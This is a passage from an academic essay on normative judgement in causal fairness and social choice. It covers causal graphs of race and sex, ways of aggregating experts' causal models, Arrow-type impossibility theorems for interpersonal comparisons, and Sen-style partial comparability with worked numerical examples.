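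Hu and Kohler-Hausmann add that these social meanings explain why sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong. If nothing else were associated with a person's chromosomes, a committee that rejected applicants for having the wrong ones would be acting irrationally or meanly, as if it had rejected everyone with size 8 feet. They would replace the causal graph with a diagram of the features that constitute the group, then ask how the group's social meaning would change if those features changed. They think people can debate what counts as fair treatment of the group only after doing this.

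If they are right, an analyst who draws an arrow from sex to department has already taken a position on what sex is, and the mistake would not show up in any amount of admissions data. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly concludes that social categories mostly do not allow the imaginary interventions that fairness tests need. Hu (2026), in *Racial difference and difference-making*, traces the difficulty to a conflict between two widely held ideas. Most scholars define race partly by the social differences that go with it, but a cause is supposed to make a difference when other things are equal.

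One reply is to change what the decision-maker sees rather than the person. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race, but she can change the name on a résumé and send it to employers. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends causal tests based on such signals and holds that they are compatible with the view that societies create racial categories. A preprint of the paper, *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, concedes that causal facts alone do not determine what counts as a signal for race. An employer might respond to an applicant's name, accent, postcode or college, and deciding which of these are responses to race requires some sociology and some moral judgement.

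In a later paper, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) discuss prosecutors who read a suspect's file and decide whether to bring charges. Suppose that when a file contains no information about previous convictions, prosecutors charge 60 per cent of suspects they take to be black and 50 per cent of those they take to be white. When otherwise identical files list the same convictions for everyone, the figures are 54 and 50 per cent. One analyst reports that race has an effect of 10 percentage points, because she thinks a prosecutor's assumptions about a suspect's record are part of perceiving him as black. Another reports 4 points, because he thinks a suspect's record is separate from race.

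Psychologists can study empirically what prosecutors assume about a suspect when they learn his race. If the perception of race includes an assumption about previous convictions, the analyst who wants the whole effect of that perception should report 10 points. If he wants to measure discrimination, he might instead report 4 points because he believes a prosecutor does nothing wrong by acting on a likely criminal record. That is a moral belief, and he has to argue for it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann complain that researchers often choose what to hold fixed on the basis of such a belief but present the result as a neutral measurement of the effect of race. They ask researchers to state and defend both their empirical and their moral assumptions, and do not conclude that tests for discrimination are impossible.

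Their distinction is useful for the relocation argument because it separates a factual question from a moral one in a choice that looked entirely contested. The two analysts can run the experiment on prosecutors together and accept its result. They then have to settle only whether it is wrong to act on a guess about someone's past based on his race. A judge or a newspaper reader can understand that question without statistical training.

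Not everyone agrees that the factual part can be settled yet. Tolbert argues in *Causal Agnosticism About Race* that it is reasonable to withhold judgement on whether race is a cause at all. A related paper, *Race, Causation, and Underdetermination*, compares race with the temperature of a gas, which summarises the behaviour of its particles. Temperature is a useful summary because gases at the same temperature behave alike in many respects, whatever each particle is doing. Race might be a similarly useful summary of income, ancestry, appearance and treatment by others, but it would not be if different mixtures of these had different effects. The paper argues that social science so far does not settle whether races are causes.

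Other researchers try to do without modularity. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses "backtracking" counterfactuals. An ordinary causal counterfactual changes one variable and leaves everything before it as it was, while a backtracking one keeps the causal laws and changes the earlier conditions as needed for the variable to have another value. On this approach, if a woman had been a man, much about the person's childhood would have been different too. This avoids treating sex as separable from its social setting, but an analyst still has to judge which alternative childhoods to consider, and people who disagree about what sex involves may well disagree about that.

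### Whether norms enter into causation itself

The claim that arrows are factual would be harder to defend if causation itself depended on norms. McDonald's *Norms in Actual Causation* describes an experiment that has led some philosophers to think it does. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants may take and professors may not. One morning a professor and an assistant each take one pen, and the receptionist later has none left to write down an important message. People overwhelmingly agreed that the professor had caused the problem, but not that the assistant had.

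McDonald argues that norms influence which comparison people make. People compare what happened with a situation in which the professor obeyed the rule, and there would then have been a pen. If they instead imagined that only the assistant had refrained, they would find that the assistant's action made the difference. Both facts hold whatever anyone thinks about pens, and the rule explains only why people are more interested in one of them. A philosopher can therefore think that our concept of a cause is normative and still accept that the world contains causal relations that are not normative.

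The admissions gap has the same structure. It would disappear if women chose departments as men do, and it would also disappear if both departments admitted 40 per cent of their applicants. A critic of the university will say that the allocation of places caused the gap, and a defender will say that the women's choices did. Both can accept the same graph, because it records only how the variables depend on each other, and they disagree about who ought to have acted differently.

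Values have more influence on what people leave out. Someone who regards the number of places in each department as settled will draw only sex, department and admission. The graph is accurate, but nobody can use it to work out what would happen if the university moved places from one department to the other. A critic could add a variable for the number of places, but only if he notices that it is missing.

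Background assumptions can affect the figures too. The earlier calculation held each department's admission rate fixed. Suppose instead that the departments have a fixed 20 and 60 places. If all the women chose as men do, 40 people would compete for the 20 places and 160 for the 60, and 40 per cent of each sex would get in. The gap closes in either case, but with fixed rates women gain 24 percentage points and men lose nothing, while with fixed places women gain 12 and men lose 12. Whether the university can add places is a fact about its budget, but whether to treat that budget as fixed is a political question, which men who expect to apply next year may answer differently from women who do.

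### How verdicts change with the graph

Zanna and colleagues also tested how far data can determine a graph when nobody supplies one. They ran three causal discovery algorithms, which infer arrows from patterns in data, on the Adult dataset, a standard set of records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. PC removes the link between two variables if they are unrelated once others are held fixed, and it assumes that no hidden variable influences two recorded ones. FCI uses similar tests but allows for hidden common causes, so it often can't determine the direction of a link. GES searches for the graph that best balances fit to the data with simplicity.

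The three graphs differed substantially. The PC graph had a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect routes through variables such as marital status and weekly working hours. The GES graph was much sparser, with a direct arrow from sex to salary but no causal route from race to salary. Of the four attributes Zanna and colleagues examined (race, sex, age and marital status), only marital status had a fully directed route to salary in the FCI graph. None of the four had such a route in all three graphs.

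Zanna and colleagues point out that GES supports only the claim that it found no route from race to salary among the recorded variables, which is much weaker than the claim that race doesn't affect pay. The dataset has no information on inherited wealth, discrimination by employers or unequal access to education, so the graph can't show these mechanisms. A reader may easily take the missing arrow as evidence that race has no effect, and an auditor who ran only GES might tell an employer so.

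The experiment supports part of the relocation argument. For this dataset, different procedures did not all produce the same graph from the same observations, and the choice of graph affects which routes could be called unfair. But the experiment doesn't show that a value judgement selects the graph. The results differed because the procedures rely on different technical assumptions, for example about hidden common causes, and those assumptions are true or false regardless of anyone's views on equal pay. Zanna and colleagues say they have not shown that the three graphs are equally credible, and they did not calculate a full measure of fairness for each. Someone who knows how labour markets work could probably reject some of the arrows.

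Zanna and colleagues cite other 2026 studies of the same problem. Nagesh and colleagues compared discovery procedures in healthcare and showed that choices about the graph's structure can affect the analysis of path-specific fairness. Su and colleagues examined counterfactual fairness when the graph is imperfect, and Valério and colleagues examined it when the graph is uncertain. An analyst facing this problem might combine several experts' graphs or look for a decision that is fair under all of them.

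Zanna and colleagues propose a document called a Causal Card, which would accompany a fairness claim from the analyst to the people who act on it. The card records the decision, the exact claim, the graph or graphs behind it, and the assumptions and omissions that could change the conclusion. It also records whether the claim holds under plausible alternatives and what the institution did in response. The analyst then labels the claim stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. On their sample card for the Adult data, Zanna and colleagues label claims about routes from the protected attributes to salary "assumption-sensitive / unresolved", and they advise against relying on any single procedure to assert or deny a discriminatory route.

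Such a card would partly answer Hu's complaint that courts see a disagreement about race only as tables and significance levels. It would show a judge that one expert had treated parole records as a legitimate reason for a longer sentence and that the other had not. Zanna and colleagues have not tested whether auditors or judges would read or understand the cards. They also offer no general rule for which alternative graphs are plausible enough to include. An expert who wanted a claim to look stable could leave out the graphs that weaken it, although the opposing expert could at least see the list and object.

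They conclude that the turn to causal fairness "relocates rather than removes normative judgment". This is a mild form of the relocation argument's main claim, since they also think evidence can rule out weak graphs and some uncertainty will shrink with better data. They don't claim that arguing about graphs is no better than arguing about error rates, and the card would be pointless if that were true.

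An employer must still decide what to do when a finding is unresolved. Zanna and colleagues think that uncertainty about serious discrimination may justify extra precautions when the stakes are high. Two employers could fill in identical cards and still act differently. One might keep using a hiring system until somebody proves that it contains a discriminatory route, while the other suspends it until somebody rules the route out. They disagree about whether applicants or the company should bear the risk of a mistake, much like those who take the sceptical and benevolent views of an unlabelled path.

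## What happens when people disagree about the comparisons or the graph

The two employers at least had the same list of graphs on their cards. In other groups, each member has a different graph, or a different view of how people's well-being compares, but the group still has to act together. It needs a rule for combining these opinions, and theorems like Arrow's apply to such rules too. These theorems are the strongest formal support for the relocation argument, because they suggest that avoiding one impossibility leads to another.

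### Opinions about other people's gains

In Condorcet's example of three voters, majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Suppose each voter has a utility of 2 for a first choice, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, all on a common scale. Each option then totals 3, and the cycle becomes a harmless tie. If everyone agreed that voter 1's feelings were twice as strong as the others', x would win with 5 points, ahead of y with 4 and z with 3. But suppose three officials, who all want the largest total, disagree about whose feelings are twice as strong.

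| Official | Whose feelings are twice as strong | Total for x | Total for y | Total for z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | person 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | person 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| C | person 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Officials A and C rank x above y, A and B rank y above z, and B and C rank z above x. Their majority rankings form a circle because they disagree about how people's feelings compare, even though comparing those feelings removed the circle among the voters.

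The officials could average their weights instead of voting. If each official's weights for the three people add up to the same total, averaging gives everyone equal weight and the options tie. But A claims only that person 1's feelings are twice as strong as anybody else's, so weights of 1, ½ and ½ express her opinion as well as 2, 1 and 1 do. If the officials instead set person 1's weight at 1 in every opinion before averaging, z wins. So to average their opinions about how people's feelings compare, the officials need a further scale for comparing the opinions themselves, and they can disagree about that scale too.

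When people disagree about the comparisons, they face what Roberts (1994), in *Valued Opinions or Opinionated Values*, called the double aggregation problem. A group has to combine people's gains and losses, and also its members' opinions about how large those gains and losses are. Roberts proved that even in the most favourable circumstances, one person's opinions must be dictatorial.

The dictator in *Valued Opinions or Opinionated Values* has less power than the one in Arrow's theorem. One person judges the size of everybody's gains and losses, but the social choice can still depend on all of them. If A's opinions prevail, a large enough loss to persons 2 and 3 still outweighs a gain to person 1, and A herself may have nothing at stake. How bad this is depends on the dictator, since someone like Robbins's visitor would count his own caste's satisfaction ten times over.

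### Preferences between lives

The theory that people are well off if they get what they prefer makes it hard to compare how well off Agnes and Brandon are, because each one's ordinary preferences rank situations only for that person. Harsanyi and others tried to solve this problem with extended preferences, such as a preference for being Agnes and eating meat over being Brandon and eating meat. They claimed that everyone has the same extended preferences, but more recent writers doubt this. If people's extended preferences differ, a theorist who wants a single answer about who is better off has to combine them. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) ask how to do so.

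Greaves and Lederman start with a rule that the legal scholar Matthew Adler proposed in 2012. Under this rule, one life is at least as good as another if and only if everybody's rational extended preferences rank it at least as high. If even one person rationally regarded education as bad, the rule could not rank an educated life above an otherwise equal life without education. Suppose that in a country of five million, each person has a one-in-a-million chance of disagreeing with the usual view about any given pair of lives. If people form their views independently, somebody will disagree on more than 99 per cent of pairs, and the rule will leave all of those undecided. It might not even rank Queen Victoria above an average Roman slave, though Greaves and Lederman take it as a starting point that she was better off.

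A less demanding rule might seem to be the answer. Greaves and Lederman look for one under weaker conditions than Arrow's. Their rule may leave some pairs of lives unranked, it can ignore irrational preferences, and it can use people's preferences between lotteries as well as their rankings. (The lotteries turn out not to help, for the reason Sen gave in 1970, as long as independence holds.) They keep Arrow's weak Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives, with lives in place of options, and add these conditions:

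- Reflexivity: every life is at least as good as itself.
- Quasi-transitivity: if a is better than b and b is better than c, then a is better than c.
- Sufficient diversity: within some set of lives, people could hold any combination of complete and consistent rankings of any four.
- Anonymity: the rule may give Annie's preferences extra weight in comparisons between lives that Annie might lead, but it must then do the same for Ben.

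Under their Spinelessness Theorem, any rule meeting these conditions gives every individual a veto over every pair of lives in that set. If one person strictly prefers a to b, the rule can't rank b above a, whatever everyone else prefers.

The proof uses the step in Arrow's proof that extends a group's power over one disputed pair to every pair. John Weymark's earlier theorem uses this step to show that there is exactly one "oligarchy", a group that decides the ranking whenever its members agree and in which each member has a veto. If someone were outside the oligarchy, swapping that person with a member would give a second oligarchy, because anonymity requires the rule to work the same way after the swap. Since there is only one, it must include everybody. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, raises a related problem for theories that say moral facts consist in the preferences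 of a community of idealised advisers, because the advisers may disagree.

Greaves and Lederman consider giving up sufficient diversity, quasi-transitivity or independence, and recommend giving up independence. Less variety in people's actual preferences would not be a good reason to reject sufficient diversity, because the condition concerns what people might rationally prefer. A theory that derives well-being from preferences should also give answers for preferences that nobody has. A theorist could instead give up quasi-transitivity and require only that "better than" never runs in a circle, which they consider possible but strange. Voting theorists have defended independence on the ground that rules that break it can be manipulated, but that defence doesn't apply here because the rule is supposed to describe what makes one life better than another, and nobody votes.

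They don't yet have a rule to replace it. They think the Borda count would make extended preferences unnecessary, because anyone willing to measure well-being by positions in a ranking could compare Agnes with Brandon by how high each one's situation comes in his or her own ordinary ranking. They see more promise in something like the Kemeny–Young rule, which chooses the ranking that disagrees with people's own rankings as few times as possible, counting every pair of options and every person. If one person in five million thinks that education makes a life worse, ranking the educated life higher produces one disagreement and ranking it lower produces 4,999,999, so the dissenter has no veto. But the rule uses only rankings, and they want a version that also uses strength of preference.

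The point about the Borda count supports the relocation argument. Comparisons between people were supposed to make all of Arrow's conditions, including independence, consistent with each other. If a theorist has to give up independence to get those comparisons, they could have given it up at the start.

But the theorem is a problem only for theories on which people's preferences make the comparisons true. If Queen Victoria was better off than the slave whatever anyone prefers, a person who would rather be the slave may be mistaken about who had the better life, and there is no reason to give him a veto. Greaves and Lederman believe other objections are fatal to extended preferences. In a companion paper, *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016), they argue that the idea makes more sense than others have supposed but is still not a promising way to defend the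 preference theory.

### Experts with different graphs

Causal graphs raise a similar problem. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, imagine an aid agency that asks experts about the risk of famine in a region. The experts all think that rainfall affects crop yields and that poor yields cause famine, but they disagree about how political conflict causes famine. One thinks it does so directly, another that it does so only by disrupting farming, and a third that it does so in both ways.

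The agency could ignore the graphs and average the experts' probabilities. Two experts might agree that drought and political instability don't influence each other and are statistically independent, but disagree about how likely each one is.

| | Drought | Instability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Expert 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

If the two events were independent, the chance of both would be 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. The average of 0.13 implies that a drought raises the chance of instability from 30 to 43 per cent, which neither expert believes. If the experts' probabilities are d₁ and d₂ for drought and i₁ and i₂ for instability, the average chance of both exceeds the product by

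(d₁ − d₂)(i₁ − i₂) / 4

This is zero only if the experts agree about at least one of the two events. Weighting the experts unequally doesn't solve the problem unless one expert gets all the weight, and geometric averages have the same defect.

Genest and Wagner, who proved a general version of this in 1984, concluded that combined probabilities need not preserve independence. That is reasonable, because a drought would be some evidence that expert 2 is the better forecaster, and expert 2 also expects instability. But an agency that mistook the 0.13 for a causal finding might irrigate fields to prevent unrest. Bradley and colleagues think a combined judgement should preserve independence when all the experts accept it for causal reasons. They therefore propose that the agency combine the graphs before the probabilities.

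Voting on each arrow separately can also fail. Suppose one expert thinks that crop yields affect famine and famine affects conflict. Another thinks that famine affects conflict and conflict affects crop yields, and a third thinks that conflict affects crop yields and crop yields affect famine. Each of the three arrows has two votes out of three, so the majority's graph runs in a circle, although no expert's graph does. Bradley and colleagues prove that with three or more variables, a rule that accepts every possible combination of graphs without circles, and has no dictator among the experts, can't meet both of these conditions:

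- Acyclicity: the combined graph never contains a circle.
- Unbiasedness: whether the combined graph has a particular arrow depends only on which experts accept that arrow, and the rule treats accepting and rejecting it alike.

### Whether beliefs should meet conditions designed for votes

Despite the resemblance to Arrow's theorem, the agency has not necessarily exchanged one value dispute for another, because several of the conditions are much less compelling for beliefs about famine than for votes.

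Experts share knowledge that restricts which graphs they can sensibly hold, whereas any ranking in an election could be somebody's sincere preference. If the experts agree on the order of events, and that causes come before effects, no arrow can point backwards in time, so voting on arrows can't produce a circle. The agency could remove the circle in the last example by separating conflict before the harvest from conflict after a famine.

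Unbiasedness is also doubtful. Suppose every expert agrees that conflict leads to famine, but each thinks it does so through a different intermediate step. A majority would reject every arrow, and the combined graph would show no connection between conflict and famine. Bradley and colleagues give this kind of case as a reason why a rule may need to take several arrows into account at once. The agency could choose the graph without circles that differs from the experts' graphs on the fewest arrows, which resembles the Kemeny–Young rule. It could also demand a larger majority. With m variables, a rule that accepts an arrow only when more than (m − 1)/m of the experts accept it never produces a circle, so four variables require more than three quarters. But the graph may then lose arrows that most experts accept, and the second stage would treat the variables as independent when few experts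 think they are.

Even non-dictatorship is less compelling for experts than for voters. A citizen whose vote never counts can complain that the government ignores her interests, but an expert has no right to have her beliefs adopted. Bradley and colleagues suggest that an agency might sometimes take the graph from one trusted expert and then combine everyone's probabilities. Their method also lets the agency rely mainly on a climatologist for rainfall, an agricultural scientist for crop yields and a political scientist for conflict. Ordinary averaging of probabilities doesn't allow this, because it gives each expert one weight that applies to every subject.

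The standard methods of averaging also assume that the experts have finished changing their minds. An agency with enough time can ask them to check whether harvests fell in years with normal rain and heavy fighting. If they didn't, the expert who thinks conflict affects the outcome only through farming has a reason to reconsider. By contrast, a voter who wants a swimming pool instead of a tennis court may still want the pool after learning everything about both.

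Roberts's theorem is therefore more worrying if the officials' opinions are value judgements than if they are factual beliefs. If they are beliefs about how strongly people feel, the officials can gather more evidence or defer to whoever has the best evidence, and little may be lost if one well-informed opinion decides. If comparisons between people express ethical preferences, as Hammond holds, there may be no expert the others ought to defer to. The theorem then supports the relocation argument, because the officials disagree about values and can't combine their opinions without letting one person's prevail.

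### Merging experts' models

The theorem about graphs requires a rule that can handle any disagreement. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) offers a method only for cases where experts' models are compatible. It is intended for policymakers who have the models but no longer have the data behind them. The models contain equations as well as arrows, so each one predicts what would happen if somebody intervened to change a variable.

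The method compares the experts' models on one shared variable at a time, such as crop yield. One model dominates another for crop yield if the other shared variables affect it in the same way in both, though the dominant model may include extra steps in between. The direct causes of crop yield in the simpler model must be its nearest shared causes in the detailed one, and both models must predict the same yield whenever someone fixes all the other variables they share. The merged model takes its equation for each variable from the dominant model. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that the merged model has no causal loops and preserves both experts' conclusions, provided that any background factors only one expert considered stay at their default values.

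One of Alrajeh and colleagues' examples concerns domestic violence. One expert describes how arrest policy affects violence and how violence leads to calls to the police and to arrests. Another describes how an arrest affects later violence through formal penalties and social disapproval. A policymaker can use the merged model to ask what would happen if she changed the arrest policy and the penalties together, which neither expert's model covers alone. However, the researchers who first merged these graphs gave no equations, so Alrajeh and colleagues have to assume that the two models are compatible.

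The method also assumes that experts who use the same word for a variable mean the same thing by it. This would be a problem for the two analysts of prosecutors' decisions, who both put "race" in their graphs but disagreed about whether it includes assumptions about a suspect's record. They would have to settle that question before anyone could merge their models.

Two of the famine models fail the test even though their variables match. In one, conflict affects famine only through crop yields, and in the other it affects famine directly and doesn't affect yields. Neither model dominates the other for famine or for crop yields. In *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2018) handle some such cases by recording which possible causes each expert considered. They prefer one expert's account of a variable if she considered everything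 the other did and can explain what the other observed. Suppose one famine expert never asked whether conflict harms crops, and the other never asked whether it causes famine in any other way. If each can explain the other's observations, the combined graph includes both effects, as the third expert's already did. If either did ask and found no effect, the disagreement remains.

When models remain incompatible, Alrajeh and colleagues try to isolate the disputed parts and merge the rest. The policymaker then gives each possible combined model a probability based on how reliable she thinks the experts are. Suppose she gives 60 per cent to the model in which conflict causes famine only by disrupting farming, and 40 per cent to the one in which it does so only by cutting off food supplies. If protecting farms would prevent a famine only under the first model, and guarding food convoys only under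 the second, then protecting farms has a 60 per cent chance of success and guarding convoys has a 40 per cent chance. She can weigh these chances against the cost of each policy.

Some methods add a moral requirement when merging models. *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018) combines experts' models so that the result always satisfies counterfactual fairness, even if the experts' own models don't. A related paper, *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018), raises the possibility that in extreme cases no fair combined model exists. Such a method may suit a bank that wants fair predictions. But a court that wants to know whether sex affected a decision could not treat the combined model as a neutral summary of the experts' beliefs, because the fairness requirement helped shape it.

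Probabilities based on reliability can also hide a value judgement. An agency can check a famine forecaster's record against past harvests, but the judge in a sentencing case has no comparable record of correct answers about the effect of race. She may therefore rate an expert as more reliable because that expert shares her view of what counts as discrimination.

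## Accepting only the conclusions that every reasonable model supports

A group can allow every model that a reasonable person might hold and assert only what all of them imply. If one expert's graph implies that race added two months to the average sentence and the other's implies nine, the judge can find that race lengthened sentences without deciding by how much or which expert is more reliable. This contradicts the relocation argument's first premise, that richer information gives no result until somebody chooses a scale or a graph.

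### Sen's partial comparability

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had considered only full comparability of well-being between people and no comparability at all. Many ordinary judgements need something in between. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) uses the example of Emperor Nero and the burning of Rome. Few people doubt that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans combined lost, even if they couldn't put everybody's feelings on an exact common scale. The Pareto comparison can't rank Rome without the fire above Rome with it, because Nero would lose his pleasure.

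Sen's method, which Roberts restates, has four steps:

1. Start with a provisional utility uᵢ(x) for each person i in each option x.
2. Consider other utilities of the form αᵢ + βᵢuᵢ(x), where βᵢ is positive. The weight βᵢ changes how much person i's gains and losses count. The constant αᵢ makes no difference to which option has the larger total.
3. Admit only weights for which b ≤ βᵢ/βⱼ for every two people i and j, where b is a number between 0 and 1. If b is 0.5, nobody's unit can count for more than twice as much as anyone else's.
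4. Rank x at least as high as y only if the total for x is at least as large under all the admissible weights.

The result is a quasi-ordering, a consistent ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. It can't be circular, because if all the weights put x above y and y above z, they all put x above z. The three officials who disagreed about whose feelings were twice as strong produced a circular ranking when they voted, but Sen's method would leave all three pairs unranked.

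Step 4 looks laborious, but it reduces to a short test. Suppose that moving from y to x brings some people gains that add up to G on the provisional scale, and brings others losses that add up to L. The admissible weights least favourable to x give every loser a weight of 1 and every gainer a weight of b. So x ranks at least as high as y exactly when

b × G ≥ L

When b is close to 0, a change passes only if nobody loses, which is the Pareto comparison. When b is 1, it passes if the gains are at least as large as the losses, which is utilitarianism. Raising b from 0 to 1 adds rankings without reversing any.

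Suppose the burning of Rome cost half a million other Romans a hundredth each of what Nero gained in well-being. Preventing the fire would then bring total gains 5,000 times as large as Nero's loss, so the test supports preventing it if b is at least 0.0002. Robbins's visitor, who claims that his caste has ten times the capacity for happiness, would have to agree. If b is 0.1, the set includes both his scale and an egalitarian's. The test then supports the £100 transfer from a man with £20,000 but leaves the transfer from a man with £2,000 undecided.

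### What the bound decides for Ann and Ben

Ann scores the garden plans A, B, C and D at 1, 0, 1 and 0, and Ben scores them at 0.1, 1, 0.05 and 0. Replacing B with A raises Ann's score by 1 and lowers Ben's by 0.9, so A is better than B only if one point on Ann's scale is worth more than 0.9 points on Ben's. Replacing B with C also raises Ann's score by 1 but lowers Ben's by 0.95, so C is better than B only if one of her points is worth more than 0.95 of his.

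| b | Value of Ann's unit in Ben's units | Pairs ranked | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | 4 of 6 | A above C; A, B and C above D |
| 0.92 | 0.92 to 1.09 | 5 of 6 | the same, and A above B |
| 0.96 | 0.96 to 1.04 | 6 of 6 | A, C, B, D |

The four pairs in the first row are the ones on which neither person loses, so a bound of 0.5 settles nothing here that the Pareto comparison couldn't. The calculation still narrows the dispute, because it shows that C and D can't come first on any scale. Ann and Ben now need to settle only whether one number is above 0.9.

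### Fairness under several causal graphs

Chris Russell, Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus and Ricardo Silva proposed a similar approach to causal disagreement in 2017. Rival causal models disagree about how a person's data would have differed under another value of the protected attribute, so Russell and his co-authors require approximate counterfactual fairness under all of them. For every person and every model k on the list,

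|f(x, a) − f(xₖ, a′)| ≤ ε

Here f is the predictor, x is the person's actual data, a is the actual value of the attribute and a′ is another value. The term xₖ is the data the person would have had under a′, according to model k. The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable change in the prediction. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* describes the task as an optimisation problem of finding the best predictor that meets the relaxed fairness condition.

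A small example shows why the condition allows a tolerance, ε. Suppose a college predicts grades out of 100 by multiplying an exam score by m. Under one model, members of a disadvantaged group would each have scored 5 points more if they had belonged to the other group, and under a second model they would have scored 20 more. Adding 5 points to their scores makes the predictor exactly fair under the first model but not the second. If ε is 0, the college can satisfy both models only by setting m to 0 and ignoring the exam. If ε is 1 grade point, the college can add 12.5 points to the group's scores. The correction is then wrong by 7.5 points whichever model is true, so m can be as high as 0.13.

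This result depends heavily on which models are included. If somebody adds a third model in which the difference is 50 points, the best correction is 27.5 points, and m can't exceed 0.044. The most extreme models determine how far the college can use the exam, however few experts believe them.

### Bounds on hidden causes

A list of graphs can't include a cause that nobody has thought of. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by admitting a continuous range of models. In one example, an analyst wants to predict American law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores. In her graph, race influences both, and earlier grades also influence the test score. She estimates these influences, subtracts them, and bases her predictions only on what remains. If the graph is right,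 her predictions are counterfactually fair with respect to race.

The graph assumes that the two remainders are unrelated, which would be false if, for example, private tutoring raised both and nobody recorded it. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore allow a correlation between them, up to a limit p_max. They fit a second model with that correlation and use it to calculate what each student's grades and test score would have been if the student had been of another race. They then put these figures into the original predictor. If ŷᵢ is the prediction for student i and ŷᵢ′ is the prediction from the counterfactual figures, the average unfairness across n students is

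CFU = (1/n) Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − ŷᵢ′)²

With two remainders, the worst case occurs when their correlation is at its limit. With three or more, an algorithm has to search for the worst case, because some combinations of large correlations are impossible. For instance, one variable can't have a correlation above 0.71 with each of two others that are uncorrelated with each other.

In the law school data, unfairness jumped as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose faster. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a small error in the model caused the first jump and numerical instability caused the last rise, so the slow rise in the middle is probably the most informative part. They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted health from satisfaction with the job, managers and organisation.

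In both datasets, the fair predictor's unfairness stayed below the scores of two ordinary predictors, one using all the data and one leaving out only race. The comparison is somewhat indirect because Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary predictors by how far their output differed from the fair predictor's, without recalculating each person's prediction under a different race. Their analysis also keeps all the arrows in the graph fixed and varies only the hidden correlations.

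Nobody can learn the true correlation from the records, so somebody has to judge which values are plausible. As with the university's missing exam results, an analyst can find the smallest correlation that would make the unfairness unacceptable, then ask experts whether a hidden cause could be that strong. Kilbertus and colleagues trace this kind of reasoning to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking in the 1950s. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. If a hidden trait, rather than smoking, explained the whole difference, that trait had to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could name a plausible one.

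### Who decides which models are reasonable

Sen's bound applies to a provisional scale that somebody has already chosen, so it is not a neutral measure of caution. The table for Ann and Ben starts from range normalization. Another analyst might start from variance normalization, under which Ann's unit is worth 0.83 of Ben's, and also set b at 0.96. Her ratios would run from 0.79 to 0.86, and her ranking would be complete too, but it would put B first, followed by A, C and D. Both analysts could claim to assert only what every reasonable scale supports, yet they would recommend different gardens.

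Roberts suggests that, instead of starting with a provisional scale and a bound, a group could include in the set all the utility functions that fit the comparisons people already accept, such as the one about Nero. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, gives reasons to think that people can make many such comparisons. Someone who says she enjoys the piano more now than she did as a teenager is comparing two people with different tastes and abilities, her present and past selves. Anyone who saves for retirement makes a similar comparison with a future self. Pivato suggests that each person may be able to judge accurately the well-being of people who are psychologically similar to her. If these local judgements are consistent, a chain of them could allow comparisons between very different people.

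*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) tries to justify a common unit of utility, which earlier theorists had assumed. Under its definition of comparability, only some combinations of people's utilities are comparable. The classical theorem deriving utilitarianism from comparable utility differences still holds under this restriction. If the definition is sound, a group would have a reason to add up utilities in some cases and not in others, without having to pick a bound, though people could still reject the definition.

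Evidence makes the set of acceptable utility functions smaller, while disagreement makes it larger. Roberts considers someone who prefers w to x, x to y and y to z. One piece of information is that the gap between w and x is larger than the gap between x and y, and another is that the gap between x and y is larger than the one between y and z. A utility function has to fit both, so combining them makes the set smaller. But if two officials each insist on a scale that the other rejects, and neither can show that the other's scale conflicts with the evidence, a set acceptable to both has to include the two scales and everything in between.

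A group can exclude the visitor's tenfold ratio for lack of evidence if it is a claim about how much his caste feels. If it is a claim about how much its members' satisfaction ought to count, the group has to call his ethical view unreasonable. Most people would do so happily, but they would be taking a side in the dispute that the set of reasonable models was meant to avoid.

Some theorists include the value disagreement itself in the set of models. In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) are motivated by issues such as global environmental policy and pandemics, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. Their criterion can leave pairs of outcomes unranked, but gains that harm nobody must count as improvements, as must suitable transfers from better-off to worse-off people.

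In a simple example, one official adds up well-being v directly, and a more egalitarian one adds up −1/v, which counts gains to the badly off for much more. Both prefer giving two people 8 and 14 to giving them 10 each. The totals are 22 against 20 for the first official and −0.196 against −0.200 for the second. If the unequal option is 6 and 18 instead, the first official still prefers it, but the second prefers equality, by −0.200 to −0.222. If only their shared conclusions are accepted, the small inequality ranks above equality and the large one is left undecided. Neither official has to abandon a principle, but someone still has to decide that these two ways of scoring mark the limits of reasonable opinion.

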